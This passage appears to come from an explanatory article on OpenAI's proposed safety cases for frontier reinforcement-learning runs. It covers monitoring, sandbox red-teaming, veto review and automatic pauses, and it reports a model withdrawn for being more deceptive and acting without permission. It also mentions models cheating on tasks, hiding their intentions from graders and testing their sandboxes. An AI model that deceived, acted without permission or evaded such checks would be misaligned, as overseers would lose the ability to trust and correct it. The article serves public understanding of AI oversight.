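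OpenAI proposed something much broader on September 28, 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, and should track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions.
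- **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using versions of the model from the training run, and fix the weaknesses they find.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch as many unwanted actions as possible, alert a person on call, and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm. Developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them.

Under the guidelines, several senior managers should also review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance as training data or to grade other models. Tracing would help with the shared blind spots described earlier, because a faulty model that labels examples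 for a scorer can pass on its faults.

Company employees would hold the vetoes, and a pause costs the company money. OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes accept that cost. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and acted without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposed safety cases would be enough, but thought they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

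OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring unexpected behaviour. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. A safety case for a deployed chatbot would need evidence of how often its scorers miss the same attacks, and a list of what to retest whenever the company replaces the generator.
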